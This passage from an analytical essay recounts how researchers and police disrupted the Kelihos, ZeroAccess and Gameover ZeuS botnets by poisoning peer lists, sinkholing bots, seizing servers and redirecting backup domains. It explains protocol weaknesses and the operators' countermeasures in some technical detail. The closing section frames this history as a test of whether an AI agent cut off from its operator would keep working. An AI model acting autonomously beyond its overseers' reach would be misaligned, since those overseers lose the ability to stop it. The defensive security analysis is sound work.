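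The lawsuit was less successful at identifying the operator. Microsoft first named Dominique Piatti, whose company owned a domain the botnet had used. According to Microsoft, it settled with him within weeks and dropped the case against him. In January 2012, Microsoft (2012) accused a Russian programmer, Andrey Sabelnikov, of running Kelihos. Krebs on Security reported that the researcher who gave Microsoft this lead thought Sabelnikov was probably only a developer and that another Russian was in charge.

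A new version of Kelihos was already circulating. Maria Garnaeva of Kaspersky Lab dated it to 28 September, two days after the takedown began, according to The Register (2012). She also found that it used two signing keys, which suggested that two groups might be controlling it.

Microsoft saw no evidence that criminals had regained the original, sinkholed botnet, and explained that someone was building another with the new version of the malware. Help Net Security's *The new and improved Kelihos botnet* put the replacement at around 8,000 machines in early 2012 and noted that the operators seemed more interested in expanding it than in recovering the old one. This fits the first premise well, since poisoning had permanently cut the operators off from their old bots. But they could still infect other machines. Kaspersky Lab's *Kelihos/Hlux botnet returns with new techniques* concluded that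 sinkholing was "not very effective" while a botnet's masters were still at large.

### March 2012: the second version

The second botnet either grew very quickly or had been larger than early estimates suggested. On 21 March 2012, Kaspersky Lab, CrowdStrike, Dell SecureWorks and the Honeynet Project, a non-profit research group, began spreading sinkhole addresses through it. Kaspersky Lab's *Botnet Shutdown Success Story* reported that more than 116,000 bots were contacting the sinkhole after six days. *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown* (Seifert, 2012) gave a total of over 129,000 at the end of the month. About a quarter of them were in Poland, and 84% ran Windows XP, then more than ten years old.

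This was a private operation. Dark Reading's *Deja Vu* noted that the researchers acted without Microsoft and its legal team, whose restraining order had supported the first takedown.

The operators noticed within hours and tried to move their bots to a new version of the program, but by then most bots could no longer receive anything from them. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike told Dark Reading that the operators could have prevented the takeover only by producing an update within 10 to 15 minutes. They abandoned their servers two days after the operation began.

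They did not give up the business. Before the end of March, Werner wrote about a third version on CrowdStrike's blog, in an article that Rossow and colleagues cite. He later said that this version had reached 40,000 computers in 20 minutes, according to MajorGeeks' *Kelihos botnet taken down live on stage*. Such fast growth is hard to explain by spam or infected websites, but it is plausible if other criminals already controlled the machines and installed Kelihos on all of them at once.

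### February 2013: the third version, live on stage

Rossow and colleagues had examined the third version and found essentially the same protocol as in the first two, so they predicted the same attack would work again. On 26 February 2013, Werner, one of the group, tested the prediction in front of an audience at the RSA security conference in San Francisco.

He poisoned the bots' peer lists so that they contacted his server, and sent them a blacklist of the six known proxies that the operators used to send orders. Bots from around the world began to connect, appearing as red dots on a second screen. Kelihos bots accepted only signed orders, but he could redirect them without giving any orders. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless described this as giving the bots new commands. Reuters' *Cyber security firm says freed thousands of enslaved PCs in demo* (2013) reported that tens of thousands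 of machines were freed.

Werner had no court order, but he had consulted the FBI and other agencies and taken legal advice. He planned to give the victims' addresses to the authorities and the Shadowserver Foundation so internet providers could warn their customers.

The operators had built two more versions by summer 2013. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* dates the fifth version to that summer, at most a few months after the demonstration.

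### April 2017: the fifth version and Peter Levashov

The fifth version ran for almost four years, and researchers watched it from inside for at least part of that time. MalwareTech's *The Kelihos Botnet* (2017) describes how its author inserted an address into the peer lists that relays exchanged, until other bots were contacting it too. He added enough fake relays for every bot to contact one at least once a day, but not so many that the operator would suspect a takedown. If he had wanted to cut the operator off, he could have started in much the same way.

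In April 2017, the Justice Department and the FBI, with court approval and technical help from CrowdStrike, spread a poisoned peer list to Kelihos bots and redirected them to sinkholes. CrowdStrike estimated the botnet's size at 40,000 machines in *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* and at 50,000 to 75,000 in its account of the takedown.

This time police also arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, a Russian spammer known online as "Severa". After his arrest in 2017, he was extradited to the United States, and he pleaded guilty in 2018. In July 2021 a federal judge in Connecticut sentenced him to time served and three years of supervised release, Krebs on Security reported. He had faced up to 12 more years in prison.

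### Five versions in less than seven years

The table sets the operations against the life of each version.

| Version | In use | Who poisoned it | Legal basis | Machines | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 2010 to September 2011 | Kaspersky Lab, with Microsoft | US restraining order | 49,007 addresses, about 41,000 computers | Two days later |
| Second | September 2011 to March 2012 | Kaspersky Lab, CrowdStrike, SecureWorks, Honeynet Project | Private action | 116,000 to 129,000 | By the end of March 2012 |
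| Third | March 2012 to February 2013 | CrowdStrike | Private action, after legal advice | Tens of thousands | By summer 2013 |
| Fourth | Replaced by summer 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Summer 2013 |
| Fifth | Summer 2013 to April 2017 | Justice Department, with CrowdStrike | Court approval | 40,000 to 75,000 (estimated size) | None |

Poisoning defeated four of the five versions of Kelihos. It is unclear whether it also defeated the fourth. CrowdStrike's count of five generations implies that this version existed, but the operators may have replaced it themselves. The dates also suggest that only the arrest stopped the operator from building another version.

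The dates also show that a version's lifespan depended heavily on when someone decided to attack it. The fifth version lasted longer than the first three combined, although it was still vulnerable to poisoning when the FBI acted. CrowdStrike writes that the operators rebuilt the botnet in a more robust form after each takeover, with several layers of encryption to make the protocol hard to analyse. Each new attack therefore took more work to prepare, but poisoning remained possible because the bots still accepted peer addresses from unknown machines.

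The arrest is the most likely reason that no sixth version followed. Defenders had poisoned three earlier versions without arresting the operator, and he soon replaced each one. In 2017 the poisoning and the arrest happened together, so we cannot tell what either would have achieved alone against the fifth version. If Garnaeva was right that two groups shared the second version, others may also have been able to continue without Levashov.

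## ZeroAccess: sinkholing a botnet with no command server

Kelihos bots got their work from a handful of controllers, and poisoning the peer lists cut the bots off from them. ZeroAccess, a far larger botnet, had no such controllers. Its operators released programs into the peer network, and the bots copied them from one another. In July 2013, Symantec poisoned part of the network and captured almost half a million bots. That December, Microsoft and European police targeted the servers behind the botnet's advertising fraud rather than the peer network. The operators stopped the fraud a day later, although they could still reach their bots.

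### A delivery network and its plug-ins

ZeroAccess began in 2009 as a way to install fake antivirus software, and its peer-to-peer protocol dates to May 2011, according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014). By November 2012 there were seven separate networks, and a program released in one could not spread to the others. Three ran the first peer-to-peer version. The other four, two for 32-bit Windows and two for 64-bit Windows, ran the second version and contained nearly all the machines. Gibb (2013), in *Lessons learned*, a talk on Symantec's operation, put the second version at 1.6 to 1.8 million computers a day in May 2013, against about 30,000 for the first.

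The peer network's only function was to deliver plug-ins. A newly infected computer had none and had to get them from the first peer it contacted, according to Microsoft's legal complaint, quoted in eWeek's *ZeroAccess Botnet Takedown*. Without plug-ins, a bot only communicated with its peers.

The main plug-ins committed click fraud. Advertisers pay a search engine for each click on their advertisements. When an advertisement appears on someone else's website, the search engine typically passes 70% of the money to the website's owner, who can therefore profit from fake clicks. One ZeroAccess plug-in fetched a list of websites from a server, opened them in a hidden browser window and clicked on the advertisements. A second, which Pearce and colleagues call Serpent, hijacked real clicks by the computer's owner. When the owner typed a search, Serpent sent a copy to its server, which returned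 the addresses of related advertisements. When the owner clicked on a search result, Serpent opened an advertiser's site instead.

Serpent was a response to search engines paying less per click to sites whose visitors rarely buy anything. Suppose a site sends an advertiser 100 genuine visitors, of whom 10 buy something, and then adds 100 fake clicks. Its purchase rate falls from 10% to 5%, so the search engine halves its price per click, and the site earns no more from 200 clicks than it would have from 100. Serpent's visitors were real people looking for something similar to what the advertiser sold, so some of them might buy.

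The operators also made money from Bitcoin mining, in which a computer earns digital currency by doing calculations. *The ZeroAccess money-generating campaign* (Chen and Yang, 2013) describes a plug-in that redirected browsers, clicked on advertisements and started a Bitcoin miner.

Both click-fraud plug-ins took their instructions from central servers, so Rossow and colleagues' label for ZeroAccess, "purely peer-to-peer", fits the delivery network but not the click fraud that ran on top of it. The delivery network had no fallback channel. Rossow and colleagues examined the plug-ins available in November 2012 for code that could reconnect bots after a sinkholing, and found none.

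### Sixteen messages to fill a peer list

A ZeroAccess bot kept the 256 peers with the most recent timestamps. It rejected timestamps in the future, so a defender could not create an entry that would stay the newest for long. Bots of the first version accepted peer lists only in reply to a request. Those of the second version also accepted lists they had not asked for, with up to 16 addresses in each. The number of messages needed to replace a whole list was therefore:

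256 ÷ 16 = 16

This assumes that all 256 false entries were newer than the genuine ones and that no other update arrived in the meantime. Rossow and colleagues called poisoning the second version "almost trivial", and their prototype completely overwrote the bots' lists in both versions.

Keeping the false entries on the lists was much harder, because other updates arrived all the time. Bots constantly announced live peers to one another. In Gibb's account, an announcement could go to 16 bots, each of which passed it to 16 more, for eight rounds:

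16 + 16<sup>2</sup> + … + 16<sup>8</sup> ≈ 4.6 billion

That is more than the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system. Many of these messages would have gone to bots that had already seen the announcement, but there were still enough to replace most entries on a list within seconds. Defenders had to keep flooding the network with their own announcements, which took a lot of bandwidth. The operators could use the same messages to regain control of routable bots.

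Unlike other bots, those behind routers could not receive announcements from genuine peers, so once their peer lists were full of false entries, the lists tended to stay that way.

### Symantec's race against an update

Symantec's plan exploited this with two groups of sinkholes. The first group repeatedly announced its addresses to routable bots, which passed them to bots behind routers. When one of those bots made contact, the first group filled the bot's peer list with a few addresses from the second group and about 250 that pointed back to the bot's own computer. The bot could then reach only the second group.

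Symantec's researchers began looking for a way to sinkhole ZeroAccess in March 2013, according to F-Secure, and tested their plan from April to June. On 29 June the operators sent new code to one of the two pairs of version 2 networks. The code removed the type of announcement the plan relied on and gave each bot a second peer list with room for about 16 million addresses. Overwriting that list would take a million messages carrying 16 addresses each.

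The operators may have learned of the weakness from researchers. Symantec noted that a report published in May 2013 had discussed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Takes Down a Sizeable Chunk of the ZeroAccess Botnet*. The report was probably the survey by Rossow and colleagues, which appeared that month. They had considered the risk and wrote that they had described their results in a way operators could not directly apply.

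As the update spread, Symantec saw a choice: "start our operations now or risk losing the initiative", as SecurityWeek quotes it. On 15 July it began to sinkhole the two networks that had not received the new code. It could still reach about 900,000 bots.

From 17 to 23 July, Symantec's sinkholes held an average of 460,000 bots a day, with a peak of 495,610. The sinkholes also captured new bots, which in Symantec's tests were active in the peer network for an average of only five minutes first.

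Gibb reports that the operation captured 58.7% of a botnet of 797,235 bots. That total seems to cover only the networks the operation targeted, since Symantec put the whole botnet at 1.9 million computers on a typical day. By Symantec's figure, the operation captured about a quarter of ZeroAccess. F-Secure congratulated Symantec but noted that most of the botnet remained.

The captured bots could no longer receive new plug-ins, but their existing plug-ins took instructions from their own servers and did not necessarily stop. A sinkholed computer could presumably keep clicking on advertisements until someone shut those servers down.

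### December 2013: seizing the fraud servers

Microsoft targeted the servers. In late November it sued the unidentified operators in a federal court in Texas, which allowed it to block traffic between computers in the United States and 18 internet addresses used for the fraud. On 5 December, police in Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland, coordinated by Europol, carried out searches and seized servers at those addresses. Microsoft also worked with the FBI and took control of 49 domains linked to the botnet (Microsoft, 2013). It said from the start that it did not expect to eliminate ZeroAccess.

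Microsoft estimated that the botnet cost advertisers $2.7 million a month, or about $90,000 a day. Pearce and colleagues put it at around a million fraudulent clicks and $100,000 a day, though they stress how rough their estimate is. The criminals must have earned less than the $2.7 million a month that Dark Reading's *Microsoft fails to nuke ZeroAccess botnet* attributed to them, because the search engine and every middleman between it and the operators took a share.

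The peer network still worked, and within hours the operators used it to send out a plug-in with the addresses of new servers. Some of the fraud resumed. But Microsoft was watching the botnet and identified the new addresses, and Germany's federal police quickly tracked them down. The new servers were offline by the next morning, according to Krebs on Security's *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013).

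The operators then sent out one more update. It stopped all the click fraud, and it contained the words "WHITE FLAG".

Boscovich, in *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*, credits the speed of the police response. He was a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, so he had an interest in this explanation, and Pearce and colleagues write that the operators' reasons are unknown. The explanation is still plausible, because the operators had to announce each new server through a network that anyone could join, and defenders received the address when the bots did. Pearce and colleagues, for example, ran 56 deliberately infected virtual machines and captured each new plug-in as it arrived.

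### How much did the seizure disrupt?

Two researchers, Yacin Nadji of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Manos Antonakakis of the security company Damballa, thought Microsoft had achieved very little. They calculated that about 62% of the botnet's infrastructure was still running and wrote that the botnet's income was "largely unaffected", as Dark Reading reported. They also argued that any action against ZeroAccess had to disrupt the peer network to be meaningful, because otherwise the operators could send out new fraud instructions.

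Click data contradict the claim about income, at least for one large advertising network. Pearce and colleagues obtained its records for 28 November to 6 December and compared the clicks from each seller of traffic in the hour of the seizure with those in the hour before. Honest sellers' traffic can also drop suddenly, when an advertiser's campaign ends or its budget runs out, so they also checked how many of a seller's clicks came from parts of the internet with known ZeroAccess bots. They identified 54 sellers who got most of their traffic from the botnet and whose clicks fell sharply or stopped when police seized the servers.

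Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way. It is also compatible with the 62% figure, because a count of servers does not measure how much of the fraud each one handled.

Nadji and Antonakakis were right that the operators could restart the botnet. About 1.3 million computers were still infected when the "white flag" message appeared, eWeek reported. Symantec's Vikram Thakur warned that the message "can change at any moment", according to TechNewsWorld.

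### The revival

On 21 March 2014, after 15 weeks, the operators used the peer network to distribute a new version of Serpent. It clicked on advertisements by itself but no longer redirected people's searches, which had been the hardest kind of fraud to detect.

That pause was fairly long for a takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of spam from internet providers which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, although those that included seizures tended to last longest.

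SC Magazine's *ZeroAccess botnet reactivates, click fraud activity resumes* reported that the security company Dell SecureWorks saw this second phase end on 2 July 2014, but Pearce and colleagues described the plug-in as still active in August. The fraud started again on 15 January 2015. Between 17 and 25 January, SecureWorks counted 55,208 addresses in the botnet, less than 3% of the 1.9 million computers estimated in August 2013. SecurityWeek reported that the operators had made no measurable attempt to add machines in more than a year. Without new infections, the botnet would have shrunk as owners cleaned or replaced their computers.

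The revived botnet still relied on servers. SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break* explains that bots received the addresses of the operators' servers through the peer network, then visited those servers to start a chain of redirects that ended at an advertisement.

### A business that ran through a few points

The fraud servers passed three of the four tests for a chokepoint: all the click fraud depended on them, there were few of them, and they were in countries whose police would cooperate. They failed the fourth because the operators could replace them within hours and send the bots the new addresses. Symantec's operation had attacked the operators' ability to send such updates. Any bots still in its sinkholes in December could not have received the new addresses, so the seizure would have been permanent for them, but nobody combined the two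 attacks across the whole botnet.

The operators also had to get paid. Pearce and colleagues describe how a criminal business makes money as a "single point of vulnerability" that can also help to identify the people behind it. ZeroAccess's operators made money through the accounts they used to sell clicks. Seizing the servers helped to expose these accounts, because the accounts' traffic dropped at the same moment. An advertising network that knows which sellers are fraudulent can stop paying them. This might not have worked for long, since a seller expelled by one middleman can often return through another, and no single company sees the whole chain of payments.

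ZeroAccess therefore only partly supports the argument's first premise. Symantec cut some bots off from their operators, but most of the botnet kept running. The longer interruption came after Microsoft and the police disrupted the income that made the botnet worth running, when the command channel still worked well enough for the operators to announce their surrender through it. Disrupting income works only against someone or something that needs the money.

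## Gameover ZeuS: peer network, backup domains and servers taken at once

Symantec's attack on ZeroAccess's peer network and Microsoft's attack on its servers came five months apart. Gameover ZeuS would probably have survived both, because its operators had several routes to their bots and could use any one of them to repair the others. Researchers learned this from two attempts to poison its peer lists, the first in April 2012. In May 2014, in Operation Tovar, the FBI, police forces in more than ten countries and a group of security companies closed all the routes over a single weekend. The operators never got the botnet back, although the man accused of leading them was still free more than a year later.

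### How the gang used it

Infection usually came in stages. According to a conference talk by Britain's National Crime Agency (2014), the Cutwail botnet sent spam that installed a small program called Upatre. Upatre installed Gameover ZeuS, which sometimes went on to install CryptoLocker, a ransomware program.

Gameover ZeuS altered a bank's web page when a victim visited it. Krebs on Security reported that the Danish security firm CSIS had found about 1,500 scripts for doing this, aimed at more than 700 financial institutions. One common type captured the customer's password and one-time code and displayed a false notice that the site was down while the thieves used the code to move the money.

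Investigators Sandee, Werner and Peterson described the gang in *Gameover Zeus* (2015), presented at a security conference a year after the takedown. They reported that it had two leaders, support staff and more than 20 affiliates, who stole between $10,000 and $6.9 million at a time. After a large transfer, the thieves flooded the bank's website with traffic. Someone also searched infected machines in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for intelligence material.

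The affiliates shared one peer network. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014), which ran sinkhole servers for Operation Tovar, explains that the operators could use the bots' identifiers to divide them into groups for different criminals. The single network was simpler for defenders than ZeroAccess's seven separate networks because a false address could spread to every bot.

### Peers, proxies and servers

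Ordinary bots formed the bottom layer. They passed one another a new configuration file every day and a new version of the program every week, both signed by the operators.

The operators also chose some infected machines to serve as proxy nodes, which carried stolen data to the gang and commands to the bots. Each bot kept a sorted list of up to 20 proxies and regularly checked that they still worked. The proxy nodes connected to more proxies, which the gang ran itself, and those connected to its servers. The gang rented the servers from an expensive "bulletproof" hosting company, one that ignores complaints about its customers. According to Sandee and colleagues, the company could supply a new internet address in two business days.

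If poisoning removed all the genuine peers from a bot's peer list, the bot stopped getting updates, but it could still deliver stolen passwords and receive commands through any proxy on its separate proxy list.

### A thousand backup domains a week

The fallback domain generation algorithm produced long jumbles of letters ending in .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info or .ru. A bot started at a random point in the week's list and tried one name after another until it found a site with a fresh peer list.

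The operators could compute the 1,000 domain names in advance, register one or two, and wait. They had done so before Operation Tovar, when a bug stopped one version of the program from updating itself through the peer network. One of the two anonymous experts who helped plan the takeover told Krebs on Security that the operators relied on the domains alone for a while.

Accounts differ on when a bot would try the domains. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) found that it did so after a week without an update. The other expert interviewed by Krebs said that every bot checked the domains "like twice a week" as a precaution. Andriesse, who took part in the attacks on the botnet, said in his 2018 lecture *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* that a bot also tried the domains if its peer list had not changed between two rounds of checks.

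The survey describes the botnet as it was in 2012, and the operators kept revising the program, so each account may be right about some version. The difference matters a lot for planning a takedown. Under the seven-day rule, defenders could have poisoned the peer lists first and spent the rest of the week taking the domains. If every bot checked twice a week, and the checks were spread evenly, two sevenths of the bots (about 29%) would have contacted a domain on the first day, so defenders would have needed to take the domains before poisoning the peer lists.

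### Ten entries at a time

A Gameover ZeuS bot kept about 50 peers, and one reply could update at most ten of them. The smallest number of replies that could replace a whole list was therefore:

50 ÷ 10 = 5

That is fewer than the 16 messages that ZeroAccess required, so the botnet was protected by its checks on each entry rather than by the number of messages. A bot tested whether a new peer behaved like a real bot and refused to list the same internet address twice, so 50 false entries needed 50 different addresses.

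Defenders could also replace entries already on a bot's peer list. The bot updated an entry when that peer seemed to have moved to a new address, so a defender could use the peer's identifier to substitute his own address. Each message changed only one entry, so replacing a full list took 50 messages. The defender also had to learn the 50 identifiers, which the bot sent no more than ten at a time, and even five requests might not reveal them all.

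As in ZeroAccess, bots behind routers picked up the sinkholes from other peers, and those with a list full of sinkholes stayed that way.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

Researchers first tried this on 27 April 2012. Andriesse reports that the number of bots contacting a monitor run by Poland's computer emergency team dropped sharply. On 10 May the operators responded by flooding the sinkholes with traffic and sending out an update that blocked 22 ranges of internet addresses. The update also filtered peers by blocks of 4,096 neighbouring addresses, presumably so that one network could not fill a peer list with sinkholes. If each block could supply only one entry, putting 50 sinkholes in a list would now require addresses in 50 different blocks.

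The researchers kept contact with about 20% of the bots. These bots were behind routers and had only sinkholes on their peer lists, so they never received the update. The operators had permanently lost the ability to reach them through the peer network. But the bots could still reach the gang's servers through the proxy layer, which the researchers had not known about, as one of them admitted to Krebs on Security.

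For their next attempt, the researchers shrank the peer lists instead of filling them. They replaced a few entries with sinkholes and made the others useless by changing their port numbers. After three rounds of checks, the bots discarded the peers that no longer answered. In Andriesse's example, a list of ten entries shrank to two, both sinkholes. The attack needed far fewer addresses, and the operators were less likely to notice it. The researchers also planted decoy peers and swapped them every 30 minutes to keep the lists changing, so that the bots would not turn to the backup domains.

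This attack sinkholed about 97% of the botnet but had no lasting effect. Andriesse blames the domain algorithm, so the decoys evidently did not keep enough bots away from the domains. The proxies also kept carrying commands and stolen data.

The operators responded by automatically blacklisting addresses that made too many requests. In June 2013 they also changed the encryption so that the key to each message was the receiving bot's identifier. The researchers' machines kept changing identifiers to avoid detection, so they could no longer tell which one a bot had used to encrypt a message.

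The blacklist turned out to be a mistake. If an attacker sent a bot a burst of messages that seemed to come from one of its genuine peers, the bot would cut off that peer in both directions. Andriesse calls this an overreaction. One of Krebs's interviewees likewise said that the operators had "clearly overreacted" and added features that defenders could later use against them.

### Preparing Operation Tovar

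The FBI's Pittsburgh office came across the botnet in June 2012, through a small business it had been used to rob. By the end of that year, the investigators had decided to go after the botnet as well as the people behind it, according to Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’*. They assembled about ten technical experts and spent more than another year preparing.

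The dates below come mainly from a speech, Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, and from court records.

| Date in 2014 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Ukrainian authorities, working with the FBI, seize and copy command servers in Kiev and Donetsk |
| 19 May | Prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtain sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev |
| 28 May | A federal court issues a temporary restraining order and lets the FBI log the addresses of infected machines |
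| 30 May | Police begin to seize servers in seven countries, and the technical team starts to redirect the bots |
| 31 May | CryptoLocker has stopped working |
| 2 June | The Justice Department announces the operation and unseals the charges |
| 3 June | The court replaces the restraining order with a preliminary injunction |

Secrecy was a constant worry because the gang could have destroyed evidence or changed the program at the first warning. Andriesse writes that a leak by McAfee, one of the companies that helped, almost ruined the operation.

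### Closing every route in one weekend

Police seized servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Caldwell acknowledged that this would not have been enough, because criminals can quickly set up servers elsewhere. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that taking the servers offline kept the operators from regaining control in the first few hours. Starting on a Friday may have helped too, because a new address ordered that day would not have arrived until Tuesday if the hosting company needed two business days to supply it.

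**Peer lists.** The team put its own peers on the bots' lists and got the bots to ignore the genuine ones. Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent who led the investigation, told Motherboard that the team needed to control fewer than ten nodes to do this. That would have been too few for the original plan of filling every list with 50 sinkholes, but it fits the later method of shrinking the lists.

The team poisoned the proxy lists in a similar way, but a bot switched to a new proxy only if its current one, or the server behind it, stopped responding. Internet providers therefore had to cut off the gang's proxies or hand over control of them. The bots then moved to proxies run by the FBI.

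Updates passed between bots were signed, but commands sent through the proxies were not, according to Andriesse. Anyone who controlled a proxy could therefore in principle send commands to the bots, perhaps including one to remove the malware. The defenders had this ability but chose not to use it, so the infected machines stayed infected until their owners cleaned them.

Researchers had worked out the algorithm for the backup domains from the malware's code, so they could compute the same names as the operators each week. They pointed these domains at a web server that handed out a peer list leading back to the defenders. Bots that had lost their peers received this list when they turned to the backup domains.

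Peterson told Motherboard that Bogachev noticed the takedown within an hour and fought for control for four or five hours. But an expert who spoke to Krebs on Security was surprised that the gang had not fought back at all. Peterson is more likely to be right, because Caldwell had already described "countermeasures attempted in real time" on 2 June. The expert may have been watching a part of the botnet where little happened.

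### The court orders and the Russian domains

The defenders needed a court order because much of their plan would otherwise have required the consent of companies that ran parts of the internet. Some domain registries volunteered to help, but others wanted an order. The US Department of Justice's *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* shows that prosecutors applied in secret, without notifying the defendants, under federal laws against fraud and the illegal interception of communications.

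The order told Bogachev and his associates to stop, but they were unlikely to comply, so its other provisions mattered more. It allowed the FBI to set up a substitute server and required registries to redirect the Gameover ZeuS domains to it and block registration of the domains that CryptoLocker used. A separate order allowed the FBI to record which addresses contacted the server, but not the content they sent. That limit was important because the infected machines routinely sent stolen passwords to whichever proxy they used.

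Registries in the United States controlled five of the six domain endings, all but .ru. Accounts of what happened to the .ru domains conflict. CrowdStrike writes that the defenders sinkholed them along with the rest, but the Shadowserver Foundation, which received the redirected traffic, lists only the other five endings. The *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015), from the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, resolves most of the conflict. The court at first ordered internet providers to block their customers' access to the .ru domains, then dropped the requirement because the government had arranged a block through ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system.

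The first arrangement was much weaker because an American court could give such an order only to providers within its reach, and about three quarters of the infected machines were outside the United States. Informal help may have made up for this. One of Krebs's interviewees called .ru "always a challenge" but added that people who run the domain name system know each other.

The algorithm kept producing 1,000 domains a week after the operation ended, so the court amended its injunction four times by August 2015 to keep up. From the start of the operation to the end of that month, about 65 weeks, the defenders had to deal with roughly 65,000 domains. Defenders have to maintain this kind of takedown for as long as infected machines remain.

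### What one missed domain could have done

Blocking 999 of a week's 1,000 backup domains would have achieved almost nothing, because a bot that used its fallback would have kept trying names until it reached the one that worked. The operators could then have used that domain to give it a list of genuine peers.

Redirecting the domains is safer than blocking them. If the other 999 answer with the defenders' peer list, a bot stops at the first one it tries. Because it starts at a random point, it has only about one chance in 1,000 of reaching the operators. With 300,000 bots, each checking twice a week, the expected number that escape in that week is:

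300,000 × 2 × 1/1,000 = 600

The operators could have rebuilt the botnet from a few hundred machines because they still had their signing key. They could have sent those bots a new version of the program, with a domain algorithm that the defenders had not yet worked out, and tried to spread it from those machines to any bot that accepted incoming connections.

Leaving .ru open would have been far worse. If the algorithm divided its names evenly among the six endings, about 167 a week were Russian, and the operators could have registered all of them. A bot would then have had a one-in-six chance of reaching the operators at each check. After four weeks, or eight checks, the share still in the defenders' hands would have been:

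(5/6)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.23

The operators would have regained contact with about 77% of the botnet within a month. This model is rough, but it explains why the team went to such trouble over a single domain ending. One of Krebs's interviewees likewise called any attack on a peer-to-peer network pointless unless it also deals with the backup domains.

### Machines, money and CryptoLocker

On 2 June, Caldwell announced that the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers over the weekend. Two days later, CrowdStrike put the number at more than two million and called that a lower bound. CrowdStrike's figure was probably too high, since estimates of the whole botnet at the time ran from 500,000 to one million machines. CrowdStrike warned that researchers' monitoring tools had filled the network with false bots, and although it tried to remove them from its count, it probably did not remove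 enough. Peterson was still using the 300,000 figure a year later.

The bots did not return to their operators' control. In a later report to the court, the government stated that "all or nearly all" active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server, and that cleaning had cut the number of infections by 31%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014). The National Crime Agency reported that the number of addresses in Britain contacting the sinkhole fell by two thirds, alongside a surge in the use of antivirus tools. By August 2015 about 30,000 infected machines remained worldwide, a tenth of the original number.

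The FBI estimated losses at more than $100 million. Cole (2014), in *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*, applied this figure to American victims alone and said that nobody knew the worldwide total. Many victims were small and medium-sized businesses, whose accounts typically lacked the legal protection that consumers have.

CryptoLocker was easier to stop because it had no peer network. It had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, and one estimate put its ransom income at over $27 million in its first two months, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). Before it could encrypt a victim's files, it had to contact a server to arrange the encryption key. It found that server through its own algorithm, which produced 1,000 domains a day.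 With the servers seized and the domains out of reach, CryptoLocker could still infect computers but could not encrypt their files.

No single layer of Gameover ZeuS was a chokepoint, because the operators could have used the other layers to replace it. Together, the layers passed the four tests for a chokepoint. Every bot depended on them, they ran through a small number of servers, proxies and registries, and the defenders could reach all of these with the help of courts and internet providers. They were slow to replace only because the operators lost them all at once and had no way left to announce new ones.

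The Gameover ZeuS takedown is the strongest support so far for the premise that takedowns worked by cutting the operator's command channel. Unlike Kelihos, Gameover ZeuS stayed down without the arrest of its alleged leader. Four years later, Andriesse described it as "down for good" and as the first takedown of a true peer-to-peer botnet. Calling it truly peer-to-peer is generous, since the survey he co-wrote classed it as a hybrid and the operation depended on seizing its central parts.

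### The case against Bogachev

A grand jury in Pittsburgh had indicted Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from the Russian resort of Anapa, on 14 counts that included conspiracy, computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors in Omaha charged him separately over an earlier version of Zeus. Investigators had connected him to the gang partly through a careless mistake. Sandee and colleagues show that the same internet address appeared in the records of an email account in his name and in the log of an administrator's sign-in to the gang's business website.

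Caldwell asked Russia to bring Bogachev to justice. The United States offered a $3 million reward, but he was still at large in August 2015, when Peterson described the operation at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas.

### A successor without a peer network

Caldwell had also predicted that the criminals would return with new victims. On 10 July 2014, 41 days after the operation began, spam started to deliver a modified version of the program, as Krebs on Security (2014) reported the same day. Researchers later called it newGOZ. The defenders still controlled the old bots, so whoever was behind newGOZ had to build a new botnet from scratch.

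NewGOZ had no peer-to-peer network. Its bots used a domain generation algorithm to find a central server, which the operators hid with fast flux. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) described the algorithm as previously unseen, while the security company Malcovery thought it was very similar to the original. Both descriptions could be true if someone had kept the algorithm's design and changed its inputs.

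The new algorithm produced 1,000 domains a day, seven times as many as the old one. James Wyke of the security company Sophos told The Register that the operators seemed to wait until the last minute before registering the ones they wanted. This left defenders little time to seize a domain after it appeared in the registration records. But defenders could still compute the names in advance, as they had for Operation Tovar, and this time they would have had no peer lists or proxy nodes to deal with.

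By the end of July, newGOZ had infected almost 10,000 devices, according to figures from the security company Seculert in Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down*. That was about 3% of the number the gang had lost two months earlier. Wyke could not tell whether the same people were running newGOZ or someone else had obtained the code.

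## What happens when the operator is cut off

More than a year after Operation Tovar, thousands of computers were still running Gameover ZeuS, but they were contacting the defenders' machines, which sent them no instructions. The argument's first premise is that bots generally go idle like this when they lose their operator, and its second is that an AI agent would keep working. Malware that runs without an operator existed long before AI agents, so both premises can be checked against its history.

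### An operator behind every network

In all four botnets, the peers relayed orders from the operators. The operators of Storm and Kelihos supplied the text and addresses for spam runs, those of ZeroAccess released plug-ins, and those of Gameover ZeuS signed a new configuration file every day. According to the Justice Department, Sality's bots likewise shared commands directly with one another but were controlled by its operator.

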